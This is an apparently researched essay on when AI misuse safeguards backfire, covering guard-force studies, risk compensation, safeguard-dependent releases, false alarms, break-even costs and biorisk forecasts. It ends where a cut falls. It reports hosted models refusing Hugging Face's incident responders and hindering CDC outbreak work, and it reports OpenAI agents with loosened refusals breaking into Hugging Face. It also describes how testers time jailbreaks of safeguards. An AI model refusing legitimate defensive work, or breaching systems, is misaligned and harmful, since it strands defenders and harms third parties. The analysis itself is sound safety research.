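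The official inquiry into the Challenger accident emphasised pressure to launch on time, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to treat warning signs as normal. Sagan thinks that trust in the backup seal explains why the managers went ahead that night, and that the other two accounts don't. The three explanations are compatible, and managers under pressure to launch may have been especially glad to hear about a second seal.

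Norman adds that security can also backfire when its rules stop people from doing their jobs. Conscientious workers get around such rules by propping open locked doors with waste baskets and writing down passwords they cannot remember.

### Bunn's reply

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that guards affect one another's performance and adds to Sagan's list. If a site expands its force by making the same guards work longer, they get tired. If it hires in a hurry, it may check backgrounds less carefully and train people less. Interviews suggested that some US nuclear plants had these problems after 2001.

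But other effects favour a larger force. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, so reinforcements might make them more willing to fight. With a larger force, a plant can also require two people to be present for any critical task, which makes it harder for a traitor to act alone. Against three attackers, one traitor could be disastrous in a force of five guards but would probably make little difference in a force of twenty.

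Bunn also shows how much Sagan's result depends on his numbers. In Sagan's example of shirking, a guard working alone is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everybody's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards do nothing at all. Bunn instead assumes that each additional guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15%, or by only 5%, of its previous level. The table gives the chance that at least one guard does his job, assuming the guards act independently.

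| Guards | Lose 15 points each time | Lose 15% each time | Lose 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Shirking occurs in all three columns, but it makes a moderately large force useless only in the first. Bunn finds the first column implausible because many facilities employ large numbers of guards, and their managers evidently don't think a force becomes ineffective once it has more than a handful. No public data show how strong shirking is. Institutional Investor's *Fail Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* presents the 75% and 15% as research findings about witnesses to crimes, but Bunn treats them as Sagan's assumptions.

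Sagan's argument is therefore a reason to design security carefully, but it leaves open whether adding guards brings a net benefit. Sagan did not recommend against adding them. In a talk, CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), he said that the exchange had made him and Bunn realise how little good empirical work there was on insider threats, and the two later produced a book on the subject.

### A simulation of the three mechanisms

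In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) built a computer model of a generic security system to test Sagan's three mechanisms. The results supported two of them, common-mode error and shirking, but only common-mode error made security backfire by itself.

In a conference version of the work, which gives the equations, Ghaffarzadegan models a site that has eight guards but needs ten, and whose managers keep hiring while they perceive a gap in security. Without side effects, hiring closes the gap. When some guards may be infiltrators, security improves at first but falls before it reaches the target. Managers respond by hiring more guards, whom they cannot supervise, and so let in more infiltrators. If guards shirk but none are infiltrators, the site just needs more of them for the same protection. If there are also infiltrators, shirking makes the collapse in security worse, because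 the extra hiring brings in more of them.

The backfire follows largely from the assumption that the rate of infiltration is twenty times as high when the force is 20% too big for its supervisors to oversee as when it is exactly the right size. If managers expand supervision along with the force, the problem mostly disappears, which supports Bunn's view that the design of the force matters as much as its size.

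The simulated managers opened more risky facilities when they felt secure and cut back when they saw security slipping. These tendencies roughly balanced, so overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire. But however weak the attackers were at first, the managers kept expanding until the system was close to its limit, and an infiltrator could then do serious damage.

Managers will cut back only if they can see that they have gone too far. In the model, their perception of security lags actual security by about six months. A company guarding against a catastrophe that might happen once in decades gets no comparable signal from ordinary experience. It could expand for years while falsely believing it is secure, as the shuttle managers did after many launches in which the second seal seemed to make the joint safe.

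### How much people compensate in practice

Claims about risk compensation often go beyond the evidence. Norman writes that people with seat belts drive faster, but offers no data. Institutional Investor says that ski helmets have apparently had little effect on injuries because skiers take bigger risks. Sagan cites research finding that safety caps on aspirin led to more child poisonings because parents left the bottles out.

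In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, enough to cancel out its benefits. Later work has mostly found a much smaller effect. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states as they introduced seat belt laws. They found that the laws saved lives, though fewer than the government had estimated, and saw no significant sign that drivers became more careless.

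This result is unsurprising given the condition for harm. American road-safety officials estimate that seat belts cut the risk of death for people in the front seats of a car by about 45%. Drivers would have to make their driving about 82% more dangerous to cancel that benefit for themselves. Some may drive a little faster, but few are likely to change that much.

*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia et al., 2019) reviewed 23 studies and also found little risk compensation. Eighteen did not support the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks, three had mixed results and two supported it.

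The evidence on medicine bottles is less clear. In *The Lulling Effect*, W. Kip Viscusi (1984) found that aspirin poisonings had not fallen as expected after safety caps became compulsory, and suspected that the caps had made parents careless. But in *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs*, Gregory Rodgers (1996) estimated that similar packaging had cut child deaths from prescription medicines by as much as 45%. Parents may have become more careless about some medicines, but the evidence for the general claim that safety caps cause poisonings is weak.

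Risk compensation is real in some settings but usually too small to outweigh a good safeguard. That is reassuring about how individual users or laboratory workers might respond to AI safeguards, but much less so about companies. A driver changes his speed by a few miles an hour and may die if he misjudges the risk, whereas a company can expand access to a model from fifty partners to the whole public in a day, and strangers would bear most of the harm. The Challenger launch is a closer comparison than seat belts because the managers were deciding whether to go ahead at all.

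### The climb to Armageddon

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne take this worry much further in their paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, arguing that efforts to make AI safe may increase the danger from it. They present this as a puzzle, because the argument seems sound but most people will find its conclusion hard to believe.

They start with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk is a safety device, but it will only help her fall from higher up, so a friend should refuse it and let her break a few bones now. For AI, the argument is:

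1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

The philosophers conclude that people should not provide the safety measures. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Their argument uses expected values, so they do not need to know exactly how much damage each level of power would cause.

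Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. One comes from *optimists*, who reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfection is hard to reach, just as a dart player finds smaller targets harder to hit. Doing damage takes much less precision. Even if AI strengthened safety and danger equally, danger would sometimes be ahead, and one such period might be enough for a catastrophe.

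*Mitigators* accept that the climber will fall but want to put a net under her. The philosophers do not object to ordinary measures such as antiviral drugs, but they doubt that any mitigation will work once AI is powerful enough. They also warn that mitigation can postpone the first failure. They acknowledge that some measures are good at both delaying a failure and limiting its harm, just as handles on the rock would help the climber go higher but also let her catch herself as she fell.

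*Holists* object to judging safeguards only by the harm of the first failure. People may learn from that failure, or AI's benefits before it may outweigh the harm. In one example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. If we do, the first successful attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but we should obviously save the village anyway. Cappelen and colleagues agree about this case, but reply that with AI nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless, and that an early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a later one. They also suggest that AI that seems safe will attract more investment and so become dangerous sooner.

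### Whether the argument applies to misuse

The philosophers exempt many safety measures from their argument, including door locks, because locking a door does not help to develop more powerful burglars. A filter that turns away an attacker is similar if the company would have built and sold the same model without it, since the filter then does not make AI more powerful. But the filter can still postpone the first catastrophe until models are stronger, which might be enough to satisfy the third premise.

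Whether postponing a catastrophe is bad depends on what happens after the first one and how long the danger lasts. Suppose an unguarded model has a 50% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, and a safeguard halves that chance. Suppose also that models improve so quickly that a catastrophe in any year would do 20% more damage than one in the year before. In the table, the damage from a catastrophe in the first year is 1.

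| What happens | Expected damage without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The first catastrophe ends the climb, and the danger never passes | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| The first catastrophe ends the climb, and the danger passes after five years | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| Catastrophes can recur, and the danger passes after five years | 3.72 | 1.86 |

In the first row, the safeguard doubles the expected damage, as Cappelen and colleagues would predict. In that case, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, and people stop developing dangerous AI once it does, so delaying it only makes it bigger. If better defences remove the danger after five years, the safeguard helps slightly, because it may prevent the catastrophe altogether. If one catastrophe can follow another, the safeguard halves the damage.

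Misuse is closest to the last row, at least where defences are improving. One group's attack does not stop other groups from trying, so preventing it is like saving the village. The first row would fit better if an early attack would shock governments into halting development and nothing smaller would. That is possible, but leaving a safeguard off for this reason would expose people to certain danger for the sake of a political reaction that might never come.

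Another part of the argument applies more easily. If a company would not have sold a dangerous model without a filter, then the filter is like the climber's chalk, because it leads the company to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided. An attacker who gets past the filter can then use a more powerful model than he could have if the filter had never existed.

### Safeguards as the reason for release

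AI companies now use safeguards in this way. A company can argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, or because safeguards keep people from misusing the ones it has. According to Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, the leading companies relied on the first argument until the spring of 2025. By late summer, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their strongest models might have dangerous abilities in biology, so the case for releasing those models depended on the safeguards.

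Stein-Perlman found AI companies' published evidence about their safeguards uneven. Anthropic and OpenAI outlined their defences and gave decent evidence that these were robust, but he thought neither made a complete case. Google DeepMind's report contained almost nothing about its safeguards. xAI said it had filters without explaining what they did, and its model answered direct requests about making a nerve agent. He acknowledged that xAI might have meant its filters to be narrow. Even where the safeguards seemed adequate, it was sometimes unclear whether the company always kept them on.

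He was more worried about theft of the weights. He thought the models of 2025 needed the third of five security levels, and that DeepMind had claimed only the second. Anthropic said it could keep out organised criminals, but its standard did not cover theft by many employees with access to the systems, an exception it had added just before the standard took effect. Refusing to sell a model would not remove this risk, because thieves can also steal an unreleased one.

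The 2026 system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic follow the same pattern, with added safeguards on the public versions of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI has also answered part of Stein-Perlman's complaint by publishing the results of its own and outside tests. Those results make the release easier to judge, but it still depends on the safeguards.

When a release depends on a safeguard, comparing the guarded model with an unguarded one can be misleading. In the earlier worked example in which blocked attackers carried on without AI, the expected number of successful attacks was 0.2 with an unguarded model, 0.146 with a guarded one and 0.13 with no model. The company could truthfully say that its safeguard had reduced the risk by 27% compared with an unguarded release, even though the guarded release had increased it by 12% compared with no release. A critic who cites the increase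 disagrees with the company about whether the model would have been released without the safeguard.

The company's comparison is the right one if it would have released the model without the safeguard, and the critic is right if the company would have held the model back. Suppose nobody knows which it would have done, and the chance of an unguarded release is *s*. Without the safeguard, the expected number of successes would be 0.13 + 0.07 × *s*. With it, the expected number is 0.146, so the safeguard reduces the risk if *s* is above about 23%. This threshold is the share of the model's uplift that remains after the barrier removes 77% of it. A safeguard that removed 99% of the uplift would reduce the expected harm even if the chance of an unguarded release were only 2%.

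The companies' policies said that models with dangerous abilities required safeguards, which suggests a low value of *s*. Anthropic also withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, which shows that a company can hold a model back. But as Stein-Perlman points out, the 2025 policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all allowed weaker safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI promised to remain more protective than the rival and to announce the change. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger, and promised to argue for regulation.

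A rival's release also changes the critic's comparison, because if attackers can already use an equally capable open model, the world without this company's model is hardly safer. Stein-Perlman considers the misuse of hosted models a fairly small problem, partly because a company only has to avoid helping attackers more than the alternatives do. He also expects everyone to notice serious misuse before it becomes catastrophic, and thinks companies could then stop offering the models widely. Expecting to notice misuse that early seems optimistic for biology, where the first clear sign might be an outbreak.

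The condition for harm also applies from one generation of models to the next. Suppose a company improves its models but not its safeguard, which keeps removing 77% of the uplift. Once a model offers about 4.4 times as much uplift as the original, it adds as much danger with the safeguard as the original did without one. A company that trusts its safeguard enough to keep releasing stronger models must therefore keep improving the safeguard, and a good test result for last year's model does not show that it has done so.

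### Keeping claims in line with the evidence

Most proposed remedies try to make others' confidence in a safeguard match what it can do. One is to publish test results. A company can report how long testers took to get past its safeguards, and what they obtained, without revealing the method. DNA suppliers could then avoid relaxing their own checks in the belief that AI companies had already stopped the attackers. Stein-Perlman criticises companies for asking the public to trust unsupported claims, and wants them to admit when competition leaves their security worse than it should be.

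Bunn recommends that independent teams design the tests, because guards are unlikely to look seriously for signs that they and their colleagues shirk. American nuclear plants have long held mock attacks, though before 2001 the regulator tested each plant only about once every eight years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security*. Bunn considers these exercises very valuable, even though the guards know when they are taking place. A test of an AI company's safeguards has the same weakness if the company chooses the date and the version. Testers who use ordinary customer accounts, without warning the company, would learn whether the safeguards are on for everybody.

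A third remedy is to say how much effort a safeguard withstands instead of calling the model safe. Nuclear regulators do something similar with a *design basis threat*, which specifies the number, weapons and training of the attackers a site must be able to defeat. Bunn prefers this to a general percentage for effectiveness, because a force that reliably stops three attackers may fail against ten. The corresponding claim for an AI model would be that experts needed seven hours to find a universal jailbreak. A reader could tell from that claim, but not from the word "safe", that the safeguard would not stop a well-funded group with a month to work on it.

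Such a claim should include a date, because the time required may fall to minutes once somebody publishes the jailbreak. If the company keeps measuring that time, the figure can provide the warning that Ghaffarzadegan's simulated managers had and the shuttle managers lacked. When the time falls, the provider of a hosted model can limit who may use the dangerous functions until it has repaired the safeguard. The developer of an open-weight model cannot reduce exposure after release, so it has to judge its safeguards correctly beforehand.

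## Weighing a barrier's benefits against its costs

A safeguard that prevents some misuse may still not be worth having if it hinders too much useful work. Nearly everyone who uses an AI model is harmless, so most of the people a filter refuses are harmless too.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's model receives ten million requests a day and one in a million is malicious. A classifier catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it flags nine of the ten malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one flagged request in a thousand is malicious.

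| Case | Malicious requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| The classifier catches every malicious request | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| It wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless requests | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| One request in 10,000 is malicious | 900 | 9,999 | 8.3% |

Catching more attackers hardly changes the share. It depends mostly on how rare malicious requests are, which the company cannot control, and on how often the classifier flags harmless ones.

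The classifier can be worth having even if most of the requests it flags are harmless, because the cost of a false alarm depends on what the company does next. If a refusal wastes $10 of a harmless user's time on average, users lose about $100,000 a day so that the company can block nine malicious requests, or about $11,000 for each. That is worth it if even one such request in a million would otherwise lead to a catastrophe. But if the company closed every flagged account, and each closure cost an innocent customer $1,000, the cost would be more than $1.1 million for each malicious request. The high proportion of false alarms is therefore a much stronger objection to automatic bans and police reports than to refusals.

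It also explains why companies use several stages of checking. Spending five minutes on each flag would take investigators more than 800 hours a day. A second, slower check that discards 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones would leave about a hundred harmless requests and eight malicious ones, which a small team can read.

Some groups may be refused far more often than the 0.1% average. If one request in 200 comes from a life scientist, and all the false alarms fall on life scientists, the classifier refuses one in five of their requests and wrongly refuses no one else. SecureBio found a milder problem of this kind in GPT-6 Astra, which refused more harmless requests than its predecessor. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI's executives have hesitated to make their models refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on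 the answers.

### When safeguards refuse defenders

Safeguards obstruct some people who are trying to prevent the same harm. The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder and wanted to use AI to reconstruct what had happened. They first sent the log to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands.

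The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours a job that they say usually takes days. Running the model there also kept the stolen passwords in the log from leaving the company. Neither Hugging Face nor Fortune (2026) named the models that refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

The intruder, a group of OpenAI's own agents, faced no such obstacle because OpenAI had reduced their refusals of cyber requests for an internal test. So the safeguards hindered only the defenders, though an ordinary customer could not have weakened them this way.

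Hugging Face got the work done, but it does not report how much time it lost. A hospital without suitable hardware, or without anyone who knew how to run an open model, might have been unable to do the same. Hugging Face nevertheless wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves.

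The evidence from biology is thinner. Digital Trends, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. This was probably the outbreak aboard the cruise ship MV Hondius, which epidemiologists boarded in Cape Verde in May 2026 (Stobbe, 2026, *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say*). The report is a single second-hand sentence, so we can't tell whether the restrictions delayed the researchers by an hour or a week, or whether any patient was worse off. It does show that restrictions can interfere with a government health agency's work during an emergency.

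A classifier makes these mistakes because it has the text of a request but usually no information about who sent it or why. Milner and Weinberger make this point about cyber defence in *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don't have*. Investigators have to read malware and reproduce attacks, so their requests look much like an attacker's. Milner co-founded the security company Echo, where Weinberger is a researcher. Echo has a commercial interest in the subject, but the Hugging Face log supports their argument.

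### Vetted access

Vetted access is a remedy for this, because a provider that knows who its users are can relax some safeguards for them. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run such programmes.

Suppose the company in the example vets the life scientists who send 80% of the profession's requests and exempts them from the classifier. False alarms fall from 10,000 a day to 2,000. If none of the vetted scientists is malicious, the company still catches nine in ten malicious requests.

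That condition may fail. Vetting admits people because they are skilled, and skilled people are the most dangerous attackers. If a single malicious insider among the vetted scientists accounts for half of the expected harm, the exemption reduces the share of that harm the classifier prevents from 90% to 45%. Checking credentials would not have been enough in Anthropic's five biological cases, because the users really were working scientists. The provider also has to judge what the work is for.

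An attacker can also steal a vetted account, borrow one from a colleague or lie on the form. Milner and Weinberger want safeguards to take more account of context, but they accept that a provider can't take claims of authorization at face value. The provider can reduce this danger by continuing to monitor vetted accounts and by relaxing the safeguards only for the subjects a customer needs. For example, it could relax them on influenza for a virologist who studies it, while keeping those against attacks on power grids.

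Vetting works badly in emergencies and for people on the margins of a profession. A company that finds an intruder on a Saturday night cannot wait until Tuesday for approval, so it has to apply in advance for access it may never use. Small laboratories, independent researchers and scientists in poorer countries have more trouble proving who they are. Excluding them is a harm to weigh against the barrier's benefits, even if it never appears in a company's accounts.

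Some companies that make DNA to order check that a customer has a legitimate reason for ordering a sequence on their list of dangers. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 for checking the customer on a gene-length order, yet it finds that few companies have adopted such screening and that cost is a major barrier. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* recounts that in 2006 somebody bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier without adequate vetting. Screening by American suppliers remained largely voluntary for years afterwards. Suppliers may therefore skip even a cheap check if doing so lets them undercut their competitors.

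### Break-even analysis

To compare costs like these with a small chance of catastrophe, an analyst would ideally know how likely the catastrophe is. When nobody does, the analyst can work backwards and ask how much a measure would have to reduce the probability in order to pay for itself. This is *break-even analysis*. If a measure costs *C* a year and the catastrophe would cause a loss *L*, the measure must lower the yearly probability by at least

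*C* / *L*.

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, applied this to the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They estimated that annual domestic counterterrorism spending had risen by about $75 billion. They assumed, generously, that the extra spending cut the risk by 50 percentage points, on top of a 45% cut from older measures and a more watchful public. The table shows how many attacks of each kind there would have to be each year, without any security measures, for the extra spending to break even.

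| Attack | Estimated loss | Attacks per year needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing | $500 million | 300 |
| London bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 30 |
| 11 September | $200 billion | 0.75 |
| Nuclear bomb in a major port | $1 trillion | 0.15 |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station, New York | $5 trillion | 0.03 |

In the twelve years after 2001, Islamist terrorists killed 19 people in the United States. Mueller and Stewart found it implausible that security measures had been preventing nearly one Boston bombing a day, and concluded that the increase in security spending was too large. However, hardened cockpit doors looked to them well worth the price. The cheapest precautions also tend to reduce risk the most. In a study of shopping centres that they cite, reporting suspicious packages cut the risk by 60%, while searching bags at the entrance cut it by 15%.

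A reader could reach the opposite verdict from the bottom of the table. If terrorists would otherwise destroy the middle of Manhattan once every 33 years, the whole $75 billion is justified. Mueller and Stewart think such an attack is very unlikely, and their conclusion depends on that judgment.

The same division shows why modest safeguards against catastrophic misuse can be easy to justify. If we value each life at $7 million, the upper end of the range Mueller and Stewart use, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people causes a $700 billion loss from deaths alone. A safeguard that costs $70 million a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of such an epidemic by one in ten thousand. If the epidemic would kill 7 million people, the confirmed toll of Covid-19, the safeguard needs to lower the chance by only about 1.4 in a million.

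### When the probabilities are guesses

Nothing in this reasoning limits how large a disaster one can assume. If the imagined pandemic kills a billion people, the $70 million safeguard pays for itself by lowering the yearly chance by one in a hundred million. No test could show whether it does, so the answer ends up depending on the largest disaster anyone can imagine.

Mueller and Stewart's earlier paper, *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), describes this habit using the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term *probability neglect*. Frightened people focus on how bad an outcome would be and overlook how likely it is. According to the paper, the US Department of Homeland Security used a scoring method that gave a target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of one, then added them. An important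 building with no chance of being attacked could therefore outrank a less important one that was certain to be attacked. Multiplying the probability of an attack by the loss it would cause avoids this mistake, but only if the probability estimate is meaningful.

The paper also quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who observes that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite. Someone who fears a meltdown can use it to oppose a nuclear plant, and someone who fears running out of power can use it to demand one. It can also be used to argue for or against the filter on biology questions. If the filter has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance each year of stopping a pandemic that would kill a billion people, it may have about the same chance of delaying the scientist who would have found the cure. An analyst who counts only the first possibility will favor the filter regardless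 of the harm it might do.

One protection against this is to treat speculative benefits and speculative costs alike. Another is to base the verdict on reductions large enough for someone to have evidence about them. That evidence can be far from conclusive. It might be a trial with novices, the hours testers spent on a jailbreak, or the considered forecasts of people with different kinds of expertise.

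### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

The most relevant forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). Forty-six experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated how that chance would change if AI gained certain abilities.

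| Condition | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with the safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The right comparison for the 0.4% is the 1.25% above it, because the experts were asked about safeguards in the influenza scenario. On these medians, the safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI added.

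The package included much more than a filter. Leading models had to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and DNA suppliers in major economies had to screen both customers and orders. The forecast is therefore evidence that experts think a combination of measures would help if it blocked the main ways around the safeguards. It does not include an estimate for a classifier on one company's model while open-weight models remain available.

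Taken at face value, the drop of 0.85 percentage points is worth about $6 billion a year, counting 100,000 deaths at $7 million each. The whole package could cost up to that much and still break even. Most of the cost would probably fall on people who want to use open models. Another reason the estimate is rough is that the difference between two medians need not equal the reduction that the median expert expects.

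The forecasters were also wrong about some things that can be checked. Most thought that AI would not match the virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. A later survey found an error in the other direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the results of the laboratory trial in which novices worked with or without AI. The median prediction was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists made the least accurate predictions, with a median of 40%, even though they know the work best. So experts had underestimated AI's ability to answer hard questions and overestimated how much the answers would help novices in the laboratory.

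After learning the result, 65 people answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major outbreak caused by people, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates covered accidents as well as attacks, and safeguards against misuse do little about accidents.

The spread of opinion matters more than the median. In the first round of that survey, a quarter of the respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. If a barrier removed a tenth of the risk of an outbreak with 100,000 deaths, it would be worth $3.5 million a year at the lower figure and $700 million at the higher one. Many real safeguards cost between these amounts, so two well-informed people can do the same calculation correctly and disagree about whether to build one.

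*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reaches a similar order of magnitude by combining historical cases with expert judgement. It considers AI that lets an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also does well in a study of the other stages of an attack. Such AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%, which the report equates to 10,000 expected deaths or $120 billion in damage a year. The report calls all such forecasts highly uncertain. Both studies also draw on expert opinion, so their similar results are weaker confirmation than they appear.

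### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could connect forecasters' judgments of the overall danger with testers' measurements of how many hours it takes to get past a safeguard. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example is for an imaginary company with a hosted model, and it concerns *novices*, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

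Experts on the threat write a set of requests that someone planning an attack would need to make. Testers try to get each request answered, and the developer records how many answers they have after each hour of effort. Real bans would keep interrupting the experiment, so whenever the developer would have banned a tester's account, it adds the time needed to get a new one to the tester's recorded time. A separate team measures how long getting a new account takes. The result is a curve that shows how many requests are answered for a given amount of time spent on evasion.

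Next, the developer estimates how the chance of carrying out an attack grows with the time a novice invests, both with no AI model and with an unguarded one. Safeguards stretch this second curve. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day, and getting *r* requests past the safeguards takes *E*(*r*) extra days, then

*p*(guarded, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(unguarded, after *r*/*Q* days).

The novice ends up with the same help and the same chance of success, but later. The effect on risk depends on how long people are willing to keep going. The expected yearly harm is the number of attempts per year, times the damage from a success, times the average chance of success across novices, who differ in how much time they will invest.

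The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose safeguards double the time each request takes. A novice who will spend 60 days then gets only as far as he would in 30 days with an unguarded model.

| Time the novice will spend | Attempts per year | Chance with no AI | With unguarded model | With guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 60 days | 3 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
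| 120 days | 1 | 0.2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | 0.0041 | 0.031 | 0.0092 |

The unguarded model adds 0.0269 expected successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.0051, so the safeguards remove 81% of the uplift. If all ten novices would instead spend 120 days, the guarded model would add 0.03 successes a year, nearly six times as many, even though the testers' results would be the same. Testers can measure how long evasion takes, but the developer has to guess the novices' patience from a survey of experts, and whether the model is safe enough to sell can depend on that guess.

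Clymer and colleagues want the developer to keep testing after release, because members of the public may find a jailbreak that the testers missed. The hypothetical developer in their paper pays for reported jailbreaks, and even buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice could afford. It also promises to repair the safeguards or restrict the model within a month of a warning. To check whether a month is fast enough, the paper simulates the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With its example settings, risk takes three months to pass the limit, because novices need time to use the model's help. The paper acknowledges that a month would be far too slow for an attack that takes days, and that the whole argument is hard to make where a few answers from the model would be enough help.

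Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their model's assumptions are false, though they think a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution. One assumption is that AI affects an attack only through the time it takes. The model also compares having the safeguarded AI with having no AI assistant at all. When other AI models are available, a developer would need to include them in the "no AI" column, or it will misjudge what its own product adds. Clymer and colleagues call this "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and argue that it is still better than none. That seems right, provided that a company publishes its assumptions along with the result, so that someone who thinks novices are more patient can redo the calculation.

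### Questions to ask of any barrier

Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*, rank biological safeguards by how feasible they are and how much they would achieve, which is a sensible way to draw up a list. To judge a particular barrier, it helps to split the second criterion into questions and answer them in order, since a bad enough answer to an early question makes the later ones unnecessary.

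1. How much danger would there be without the barrier?
2. What share of that danger comes from attackers whom the barrier stops?
3. How much of it returns when those attackers take their next-best route?
4. Does anyone use the warnings or the extra time?
5. What does the barrier cost, including the harm to honest users and defenders?
6. Does the barrier lead anyone to take a risk they would otherwise have avoided?
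7. Is the harm averted larger than the cost, and which number would reverse the answer?

All the numbers in the three applications below are invented. In the two biological cases, the catastrophe is an epidemic that kills 100,000 people and causes a loss of $700 billion.

### A classifier on a hosted model

Suppose that an unguarded hosted model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of the epidemic, compared with a world without AI. The classifier stops attackers who account for 60% of this added risk. They move to open-weight models that give them half as much help, so blocking them removes 30% of the added risk. Investigators who follow up blocked requests remove another 10%. The total reduction is 0.04 percentage points, which is worth $280 million a year.

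The company spends $60 million a year on the classifier and its investigators. The false alarms in the earlier example cost harmless users nearly $40 million worth of time. The total cost is about $100 million, far less than the benefit, so the classifier is worth having.

The conclusion changes if open models improve. If they gave blocked attackers 95% of the hosted model's help, the classifier and the investigators together would avert only $91 million in harm. A classifier may therefore be worth its cost when a model is new but not a year later, unless the company has made it cheaper or the hosted model has moved ahead again. The conclusion also changes if the unguarded model would add less than about 0.036 percentage points to the risk, and informed people's estimates differ by far more than that.

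The sixth question changes the baseline for judging the classifier. If the company would not have released the model without it, attackers would all have used open models, and the added danger would have been 0.05 percentage points. With the guarded release it is 0.06. The extra 0.01 points amount to $70 million a year in expected harm, and adding the classifier's cost brings the total to $170 million. The release still increases the danger, but a popular model could easily be worth more than that total to honest users.

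### Refusal training on an open-weight model

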